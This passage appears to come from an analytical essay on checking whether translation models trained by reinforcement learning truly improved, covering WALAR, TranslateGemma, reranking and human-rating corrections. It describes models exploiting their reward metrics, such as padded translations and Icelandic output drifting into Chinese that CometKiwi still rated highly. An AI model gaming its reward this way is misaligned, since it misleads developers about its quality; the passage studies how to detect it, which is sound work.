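A direct test would have Gemini grade output known to exploit MetricX. Liu and colleagues trained suitable models for their ablation but report Gemini scores only for the starting model and the fully trained one. They have therefore not shown that their check catches a known case of gaming.

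The model trained on MetricX alone would be a poor choice for this test under the penalty rule. It wrote in the wrong language 92.43% of the time, so its average score could not exceed 7.57 even if Gemini gave every other translation full marks. Its scores without the penalty would be more useful, because they would show whether Gemini itself marks down a Korean answer to a request for Chinese.

The model trained with MetricX and the language check would be a better test of Gemini, because xCOMET* rated it slightly above the fully trained model even though its translations were too long. If Gemini graded it clearly lower than the fully trained model, that would show that Gemini catches padding that xCOMET misses. If Gemini preferred it, the 9.78 points would be much weaker evidence of better translation.

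Without that test, the best support that doesn't come from a neural metric is spBLEU, which fell for that model and rose with the full reward. But spBLEU is not fully independent of the training either, because Liu and colleagues used it to choose the weight of the alignment term. They did this on the validation part of FLORES-101, whose references probably resemble those Gemini received for the test.

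The changes also differ a good deal between groups of directions:

| Translation | spBLEU | xCOMET* | MetricX* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | +2.34 | +7.76 | +2.36 |
| Into English | +0.32 | +1.77 | +0.48 |
| Into Turkish | +5.79 | +8.26 | +2.61 |
| Into Swahili | +3.94 | +8.52 | +2.61 |
| Into Arabic | +0.31 | +10.45 | +3.07 |

For Turkish and Swahili, all three metrics improve clearly. Arabic has the largest gains of the fourteen groups on the two neural metrics, but the smallest gain on spBLEU. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten models in each direction. For translation into Arabic, the trained model ranked first on xCOMET* in every direction that metric covers, but its average rank on spBLEU was 5.6.

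The spBLEU metric may miss real improvements in Arabic wording, or the neural metrics may give higher scores for something other than quality. The averages also cover different sets of source languages. Gemini's overall score can't show which explanation is right, because translation into Arabic makes up only a fourteenth of it.

A translation model that never trained on MetricX, such as NLLB-200-1.3B, an older and smaller model from Meta, would be another useful control. NLLB scored 24.32 on spBLEU, well above the trained model's 19.49, but the two were almost equal on xCOMET*, at 71.24 and 71.34. We would expect this pattern if training had inflated xCOMET*, though it could also come from the languages that xCOMET doesn't support. NLLB also scored higher on MetricX*, at −4.84 against −5.40, so training on that metric had not inflated the trained model's score enough to overtake NLLB's.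 If Gemini also graded NLLB's output, we could see whether it rates NLLB well above the trained model, as spBLEU does, or about the same, as xCOMET* does.

The effect of any shared error would depend on its size. In the earlier example with a covariance of 0.5, the second evaluator overstated the true gain by half. If Gemini did the same here, the true gain would be about 6.5 points on its scale instead of 9.78. This is a moderate case, and the true gain could be lower because training can break the assumptions behind that example.

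### The same conditions for both models

This premise has the best support. Both versions translated the same sentences, using greedy decoding and the prompt that LLaMAX's developers had used. Gemini graded each translation separately, so the order of presentation could not favour either version.

Contamination is also an unlikely explanation. The training material was news text in single languages, without translations. Liu and colleagues searched it for overlaps with the test sentences and treated a sentence as contaminated if the longest match covered more than 70% of a test sentence's tokens. Smaller overlaps may have remained, but in the contamination experiments described earlier, leaking the source sentences alone had no consistent effect on BLEU.

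Training and testing used the same prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to follow that prompt more reliably, for instance by stopping once the translation is complete. This benefits anyone who uses the same prompt. With a different prompt, or with a few sample translations added, the starting model might do better and the gain might be smaller.

### Points for writing in the right language

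Gemini's average can rise just because fewer translations receive the automatic score of 0. If w is the share of output in the wrong language and q is the average score of the rest, the published average is

$$S = (1 - w)\,q$$

Liu and colleagues give the values of S and w, and dividing S by 1 − w yields q:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gemini score, with penalty (S) | 57.25 | 67.03 |
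| Output in the wrong language (w) | 7.67% | 4.44% |
| Average score of the rest (q), calculated | 62.01 | 70.14 |

The score of output in the right language therefore rose by about 8.1 points. To divide the whole gain between the two causes, we can weight each change by the average of the other quantity before and after:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{0.939 \times 8.14}_{\text{better output}} + \underbrace{0.0323 \times 66.1}_{\text{right language}} \approx 7.65 + 2.13$$

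Better output accounts for about 7.65 points and the language rate for 2.13. This split is calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures, and they do not publish it themselves. It assumes that the wrong-language rates describe the same translations that Gemini graded and that every translation direction counts equally. The halfway weighting is a convention, but using only the values from before or after training keeps the language-rate part between 2.00 and 2.27.

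The published rates are not entirely consistent, though. Liu and colleagues also list the share of output in the right language for each of the fourteen groups, and for the starting model these shares imply an average wrong-language rate of 8.3%, not 7.67%. The list gives 83.29% for translation into both Arabic and Swahili, so one of the two may be a copying error. If the rate is 8.3%, better output would account for 7.22 points and the change in the wrong-language rate for 2.56.

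The split also treats translations that switched to the right language as average. They may well be worse than average, since a model is more likely to use the wrong language when it is weak in the requested one. Suppose these translations, 3.23% of the total, scored 40 after training, and the rest stayed in the right language. The average score of the rest must then have risen from 62.0 to 71.2, a larger improvement than the simple calculation gives.

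The 2.13 points are less trustworthy than the other 7.65 because GlotLID was used in both the training reward and the evaluation penalty. This is metric interference in language identification. A model could learn to score well on GlotLID without always writing in the right language, for instance by mixing languages. The reward also uses MaskLID to catch such mixtures, but MaskLID runs on the same GlotLID model, according to LeiLiLab's setup instructions.

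We can limit how much the penalty might have distorted the result. Suppose Gemini would have given wrong-language output an average score of s instead of 0, for both versions of the model. Without the penalty, the gain would then be

$$9.78 - 0.0323\,s$$

which is 9.46 points for s = 10 and 6.55 points for s = 100. Even in an absurdly unfavourable case, with 100 for all the starting model's wrong-language output and 0 for all the trained model's, the averages would be 64.92 and 67.03. The penalty can therefore change the size of the gain but can't account for all of it, as long as the published rates are roughly right.

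The 8.1-point gain on output in the right language is larger than the 6.1-point threshold that Lavie and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.1. But that threshold doesn't apply to Gemini, which is a different model and also had a reference translation.

### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also had people compare translations from before and after training in two directions, Azerbaijani to Portuguese and English to Kannada. The raters saw the two translations in random order and chose the better one or declared them equal. The published win and tie rates leave the following share of losses:

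| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

For Kannada, the trained model won about five times as often as it lost. For Portuguese, its advantage was much smaller, and raters preferred the old translation in almost a quarter of cases. Training can therefore improve a translation direction overall while making many individual translations worse.

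The preprint doesn't give the number of translations compared, so we can only calculate how convincing the results would be for different sample sizes. A sign test leaves out the ties and asks whether wins and losses could have come from tossing a fair coin:

$$z = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\sqrt{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}}$$

Each direction has 100 comparisons. Azerbaijani to Portuguese has 42 wins and 24 losses, which gives z = 18/√66, or about 2.2. If the two versions were equally good, values beyond 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

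| Assumed number of comparisons | z, Azerbaijani to Portuguese | z, English to Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

The Kannada result would be convincing even with a small sample, but the Portuguese result needs about 80 comparisons to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test assumes that the judgments are independent. If several raters judged the same translations, 100 judgments would contain less information than 100 independent ones.

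The raters were native speakers from the university lab, paid the US minimum wage. The preprint doesn't report which language of each pair they spoke natively or how well they knew the other. A rater who reads Portuguese but not Azerbaijani could easily miss the kind of invented clause that MetricX doesn't penalize. If the raters read both languages well, their preference is the best evidence in the evaluation that the improvement goes beyond fluency.

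Some of the wins may also come from the trained model answering in the right language more often. For translation out of English, the average share of answers in the right language rose only from 90.3% to 92.7%, far too little to explain a 41-point difference between wins and losses. The rate for Kannada alone may have changed more.

Only one of the two directions is in the set that Gemini graded. Neither Azerbaijani nor Portuguese is among the seven languages, so the Portuguese comparison tests whether the improvement extends beyond that set. The test is fairly demanding in one respect because Azerbaijani was not a source language in training. However, it does not check any of the Gemini scores in the published average.

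Even if both results are real, two directions are weak evidence about all 1,414. If Liu and colleagues had picked the two at random and training had improved only half of all directions, both would still show an improvement a quarter of the time. If training had improved 22%, both would do so about 5% of the time, so two successes give good grounds for rejecting only shares below roughly 22%. Liu and colleagues also don't say in the preprint how they chose the two directions. If the choice depended on which native speakers worked in the lab, the results support even less than this calculation suggests.

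## Checking the judge against human raters

Human raters covered only two translation directions when they compared output from before and after WALAR's training. Other teams have asked people to rate more of the output that a metric had rewarded, and those raters confirmed some of the gains and contradicted others.

### TranslateGemma

Google's TranslateGemma models, published in January 2026, have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google first fine-tuned its general Gemma 3 models on translations. For much of this material, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each source text 128 times and MetricX-24 picked the best versions. Google then used reinforcement learning with five reward signals:

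- MetricX-24 without a reference, converted to 5 minus the score so that higher is better
- AutoMQM, a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned to mark errors as MQM raters do
- chrF, measured against synthetic references
- a naturalness judge, which marks passages that don't sound like a native speaker
- a general reward model for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions

MetricX therefore helped to choose the training data, supplied part of the reward and then measured the result. COMET-22 was not among the rewards. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives these averages for 55 language pairs, where lower is better for MetricX:

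| Size | MetricX, Gemma 3 | MetricX, TranslateGemma | COMET-22, Gemma 3 | COMET-22, TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12B | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

Professional translators then marked errors in the output of three of these models, using MQM. One rater judged all three versions of each passage, so a strict or lenient rater affected the models equally. Lower scores are better, and the last row is calculated from the others:

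| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
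| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| Average | 6.43 | 5.85 | 7.94 |

The raters confirmed that the 27B model had improved in seven of the ten language pairs, with gains of 0.7 to 1.7 points. They found almost no difference for the two pairs into German, although the MetricX score for English to German had improved from 1.63 to 1.19. Japanese to English got worse by 1.8 points. Google traced the decline to mistranslated names and found fewer errors of other kinds.

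On average, the human score improved by 9% and MetricX by 23.5%. The raters and the metric scored different texts and partly different languages, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure gaming. Nobody rated a model that had only been fine-tuned, so the human ratings also can't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards and how much from the fine-tuning.

The 12B model's results are more troubling because the raters disagreed with both metrics. The metrics put it ahead of the untrained 27B model, at 3.60 against 4.04 on MetricX, where lower is better, and 83.5 against 83.1 on COMET-22. The raters scored it worse in seven language pairs, equal in one and better in two. For Serbian, it was worse by 5.4 points, which is more than the MQM weight of a major error. The automatic test covered only translation out of English, but the raters also scored the 12B model worse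 on the seven pairs from English, at 6.26 against 5.17. Google's claim that its smaller trained models often match or exceed larger untrained ones therefore depends mainly on the metrics. COMET-22 wasn't part of the reward, but checking MetricX against it would still have led to the wrong conclusion that the 12B model was better.

### Choosing among 1,024 translations

Optimising against a metric can also produce large gains that people confirm. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, had Qwen2.5 models of five sizes generate up to 1,024 translations of each sentence. CometKiwi picked the best one, and other metrics evaluated it. Four bilingual raters then scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model, using ESA. These are the average scores out of 100:

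| Model | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | +16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | +22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | +9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | +5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | +5.16 |
| Human reference | 73.49 | – | – |

The raters saw an improvement at every model size. They also ranked the 3B model with 1,024 candidates above the 7B and 14B models with one. No smaller model scored above a larger one on BLEU or chrF++. Both scores, averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, rose up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. A developer who trusted only these lexical metrics would have missed much of the benefit.

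Small score differences mean little with only 50 segments. For example, the 7B model's single translations had a lower average than the 3B model's but a higher median, 50.00 against 46.62. The 72B model's lead of about one point over the human reference is therefore not evidence that it translates better than people.

Tan and colleagues used the same method to translate English into Icelandic, a language in which the Qwen models are weak. Scores on the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The models had begun to mix Chinese into the Icelandic. In one example, CometKiwi gave 0.30 to the first translation and 0.80 to the one selected from 1,024 candidates, which was almost entirely in Chinese. Human approval of the Japanese results therefore doesn't show that the Icelandic translations are good, even with the same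 models, selection metric and number of candidates.

### Where metrics, judges and people agree

Few evaluations of optimised systems combine LLM judges, human ratings and a metric the system wasn't optimised for. *PEGRL* (2026) compares a translation model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained by a rival method. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, shown each pair of translations in random order, preferred the new model in all four directions tested. Scores on xCOMET, which was not part of the reward, also improved. *PEGRL* acknowledges that this doesn't fully rule out effects specific to a metric. Human ratings of the same pairs would have been a stronger check.

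| Comparison | Metrics | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALAR, before and after training | MetricX, xCOMET and spBLEU up | Gemini 3 Flash up | Preferred the trained model in both directions tested |
| TranslateGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B | MetricX up in all 55 pairs, average COMET-22 up | – | Better in 7 pairs of 10, about equal in 2, worse in 1 |
| TranslateGemma 12B and Gemma 3 27B | MetricX and COMET-22 favour the 12B model | – | 12B model worse in 7 pairs of 10 |
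| Reranking, English–Japanese | Neural metrics up, lexical metrics level off | – | Better at all five sizes |
| Reranking, English–Icelandic | Neural metrics up, chrF++ mostly down | – | – |
| Post-editing-guided training and its rival | xCOMET up | Two judges prefer it | – |

The judge column is empty for TranslateGemma 12B, where metrics and human raters disagree most clearly, so we don't know whether a judge would have agreed with the raters.

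*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* compares COMET, chrF++ and Gemini 3 Flash with native speakers' ratings of individual translations. Across five languages, the two metrics' correlations with these ratings were between 0.27 and 0.62, while Gemini's were at least 0.73. The translators in this study had instructions about audience and purpose. Gemini also received these instructions, but neither metric has an input for them, which may explain part of Gemini's advantage.

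### How large a gain people notice

A developer who can't afford raters may want to convert a metric gain into a likely human verdict. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, built such a conversion from 6,530 pairs of systems in a private collection covering 94 languages. For each size of metric difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often human raters ranked the two systems in the same order as the metric. They then fitted a curve:

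$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here x is the difference in the metric's score, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ controls how quickly it gets there. These are the differences needed for three levels of agreement:

| Agreement with people | BLEU | spBLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 2.46 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.24 |
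| 90% | never | 5.57 | 3.05 | 0.94 | 1.99 |

The percentages refer to pairs of systems. If one system leads another by 0.94 on COMET-22, there is a 90% chance that its average human score is also higher. This doesn't mean that nine in ten readers would notice the difference.

The conversion from COMET gains to agreement with human raters is based on ordinary systems, so it overstates agreement for a system optimised on a metric. Suppose a system gains 0.94 on COMET-22 and half of that is inflation. The remaining 0.47 would correspond to about 76% agreement instead of 90%. If four fifths of the gain is inflation, agreement drops to about 60%. The developer can't tell from COMET which case applies.

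WALAR's gain of 2.22 in spBLEU corresponds to about 78% agreement with human raters. Its gain of 6.37 in xCOMET* is far above the 2.74 points that correspond to 95% agreement, but that threshold applies to a larger version of xCOMET and to scores without a language penalty. TranslateGemma 12B's lead of 0.4 on COMET-22 over the untrained 27B model corresponds to a little over 70% agreement, and in this case the raters disagreed with the metric. Some disagreement is expected at that rate, so one case doesn't refute the conversion.

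Kocmi and colleagues also found that metrics work better for comparing successive versions of one system than for comparing unrelated systems. The system with a 2-point BLEU lead was the one people preferred about 90% of the time for versions of one system, and about 55% of the time for unrelated systems. A model before and after reinforcement learning is also two versions of one system, but the higher agreement may not hold there because the training itself pushed up the score. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiments, testing on more sentences made the p-value smaller but left the difference between the systems about the same.

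The study left out metrics based on large language models because other researchers can't replicate results from closed models. It therefore offers no conversion for Gemini's gain of 9.78 points.

### Testing the judge on known cases

Before relying on a judge, a team can test it on models that people have already compared. The team should choose the judge's version, the prompt and the penalty for wrong-language output before training starts, and keep them unchanged. If it tries five prompts after training and reports the one with the largest gain, it has selected for the judge's errors.

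The test needs a control model known to exploit the metric. One candidate is Liu and colleagues' over-translating model, which was trained with MetricX and a language check. TranslateGemma 12B and the untrained Gemma 3 27B are another useful pair, because the metrics and the raters ranked them in opposite orders. They would be an especially hard test for a Gemini judge, because TranslateGemma learned from Gemini's translations. Reranking Icelandic translations is an easy way to get bad translations with high scores, but a judge that notices Chinese in an Icelandic text may still miss an invented clause.

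The test also needs a genuine improvement, since a judge that marks down every unfamiliar translation would pass the first part. TranslateGemma 27B and 12B would work well here because the raters preferred the larger model in all ten language pairs. The two controls together can produce these results:

| Judge's score for the gaming model | Judge's score for the better model | Likely explanation |
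|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The judge can tell this kind of gaming from improvement |
| Rises | Rises | The judge shares the metric's weakness |
| Stays level | Stays level | The judge is insensitive, or weak in the language |
| Falls | Falls | The judge prefers the starting model's style |

Neither the judge nor the human raters should know which model produced which translation. If the judge compares each pair in both orders and the winner changes, the team can count that pair as a tie.

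Finally, a bilingual reader should examine the segments on which the metric and the judge disagree most. The two use different scales, so the team should first divide each segment's change in score by the standard deviation of the same scorer's changes across all segments. Where the metric rises sharply and the judge's score falls, the reader may find invented content or a good translation that the judge misinterpreted. Where the opposite happens, the judge may have given a higher score for fluency alone.

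A judge that passes this test can detect the faults in the control models. Training on a new reward may produce different faults, so the team still needs human ratings of the newly trained model.

### Correcting the judge's gain with a small human sample

Those ratings can also correct the judge's estimate. The method, prediction-powered inference, combines a large number of automatic scores with a small number of human ones. The judge grades every test sentence before and after training, and people do the same for a random sample:

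$$\text{corrected gain} = \text{judge's mean gain} + \text{mean of (human gain} - \text{judge's gain)}$$

The second mean covers only the sentences that both the raters and the judge have graded. If the raters' score for a sentence rises by 4 points and the judge's rises by 10, that sentence contributes −6.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The judge reports an average gain of 9.8 points. On 200 shared sentences, the mean correction is −3 and its standard deviation is 20. The corrected gain is 6.8, with a 95% margin of

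$$1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 2.8$$

so the true gain probably lies between 4.0 and 9.6. This ignores the judge's own sampling error, which is small if the test set is large. If the judge's gains have a standard deviation of 25 over 10,000 other sentences, the margin is still 2.8 after rounding. Halving it would take 800 human-rated sentences.

The shared sample has to be random, so the team can't reuse the segments it picked for their large disagreements.

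The sample must also contain the trained model's own output, because training may have changed the judge's error. Suppose the judge overrates the starting model's translations by 2 points and the trained model's by 5. A team that checks the judge on old competition entries might find it 2 points too generous, assume that this error cancels in the comparison, and leave the gain at 9.8. The team needs human ratings of both versions to learn that it should subtract 3 points from the gain. If it then trains the model further, it needs a new sample.

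### How much human work a metric saves

The simple correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Suppose that the judge's gains and the raters' gains both vary between sentences with a standard deviation of s, and that r is the correlation between them. The standard deviation of their difference is then

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

which is larger than s whenever r is below 0.5. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, avoid this problem by giving the automatic scores a weight λ:

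$$\hat\delta = \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_U(\Delta J) + \text{mean}_L(\Delta H - \lambda\,\Delta J)$$

ΔH and ΔJ are the human and automatic score differences on a sentence, L is the set of sentences with human ratings, and U is the set without them. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, while λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The best λ is the covariance of ΔH and ΔJ divided by the variance of ΔJ, reduced slightly if U is not much larger than L.

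In the six WMT datasets tested, r averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 across metrics and system pairs. If r is 0.25 and s is 20, the simple correction has a standard deviation of 24.5, compared with 20 for human ratings alone. With the best λ, which is 0.25 here, the standard deviation falls to 19.4.

When U is much larger than L, the share of human ratings that a metric saves is r². Gao, Sicilia and Shi averaged this share over all pairs of systems. GEMBA is the only prompted judge included in this table, and the 2022 datasets had no scores from it:

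| Dataset | Best metric | Saved by the best metric | Saved by GEMBA | Saved by chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | – | 2.7% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | – | 2.0% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | – | 1.0% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 7.9% |

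A saving of 15.5% is useful but modest. It means that 169 human-rated sentences with the metric are as informative as 200 without it. For Japanese to English, GEMBA was third of 35 metrics at ranking systems but only sixteenth in the work it saved, which depends on its accuracy on single sentences. Newer judges may save more, but a team would have to measure this on differences between two systems, because metrics usually correlated less well with those differences than with the scores of single translations.

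Confidence intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, and only about 30% of them contained the true difference in human ratings, when 95% should have. With the human correction, close to 95% did.

Unlike the conversion from metric gains, this method still works if a model has exploited the metric. The human sample corrects the inflated average, so gaming can only reduce how much work the method saves. A team could therefore use MetricX this way even for a model trained on it.

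The two versions of the model should translate the same sentences. In the three 2022 datasets, human-only comparisons had on average more than twice the variance when the sentences were different than when they were the same. Very small samples also need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 human-rated sentences and no real difference, the usual test for the corrected gain showed an improvement up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test that randomly flips the signs of the differences, like the one used in SPA, stayed close to 5%.

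### How far to trust the raters

The correction makes the estimate agree with the raters on average, so any preference the raters share also affects the estimate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes human evaluators as differing in skill, training, motivation and leniency. It reports low agreement both among people and among language models, with large differences between rating methods, language pairs and domains. On some tasks, a language model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

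Such a result can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.48, the typical figure for ESA, and their errors are independent and equally large. Each rater then correlates with true quality at

$$\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.69$$

A judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate with either rater at 0.69, compared with 0.48 between the two raters. A less accurate judge could also correlate with one rater better than the other rater does, because its scores contain less random error. Gemini 3 Flash's correlations of 0.73 and above exceed 0.69, so the raters in that study were probably more consistent than usual, or Gemini's scores reflected some of the raters' preferences.

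Noisy raters are better for measuring a gain than a consistent but biased judge, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. For the same number of ratings, rating more sentences once is usually better than rating fewer sentences several times. The sentences should still be split among more than one rater, because if one person rates all 200, the margin of 2.8 doesn't cover the possibility that another rater would have seen a different gain.

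Human rating is practical for one language pair. At about a minute per translation, roughly the pace of the professionals in the Contrastive ESA study, rating translations of 200 sentences from before and after training takes under seven hours. Doing this for all 1,414 of WALAR's directions would take more than 9,000 hours, and for many of them a team would struggle to find anyone who reads both languages well.

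FLORES-101 has the same sentences in each of its languages, so someone who reads Kannada and English could check a translation from Azerbaijani into Kannada against the English version. The team would then need raters for about 100 languages instead of 1,414 directions. The English and Azerbaijani versions may differ in small ways, so these raters could wrongly mark some faithful translations as errors, but they would still notice an invented or missing clause.
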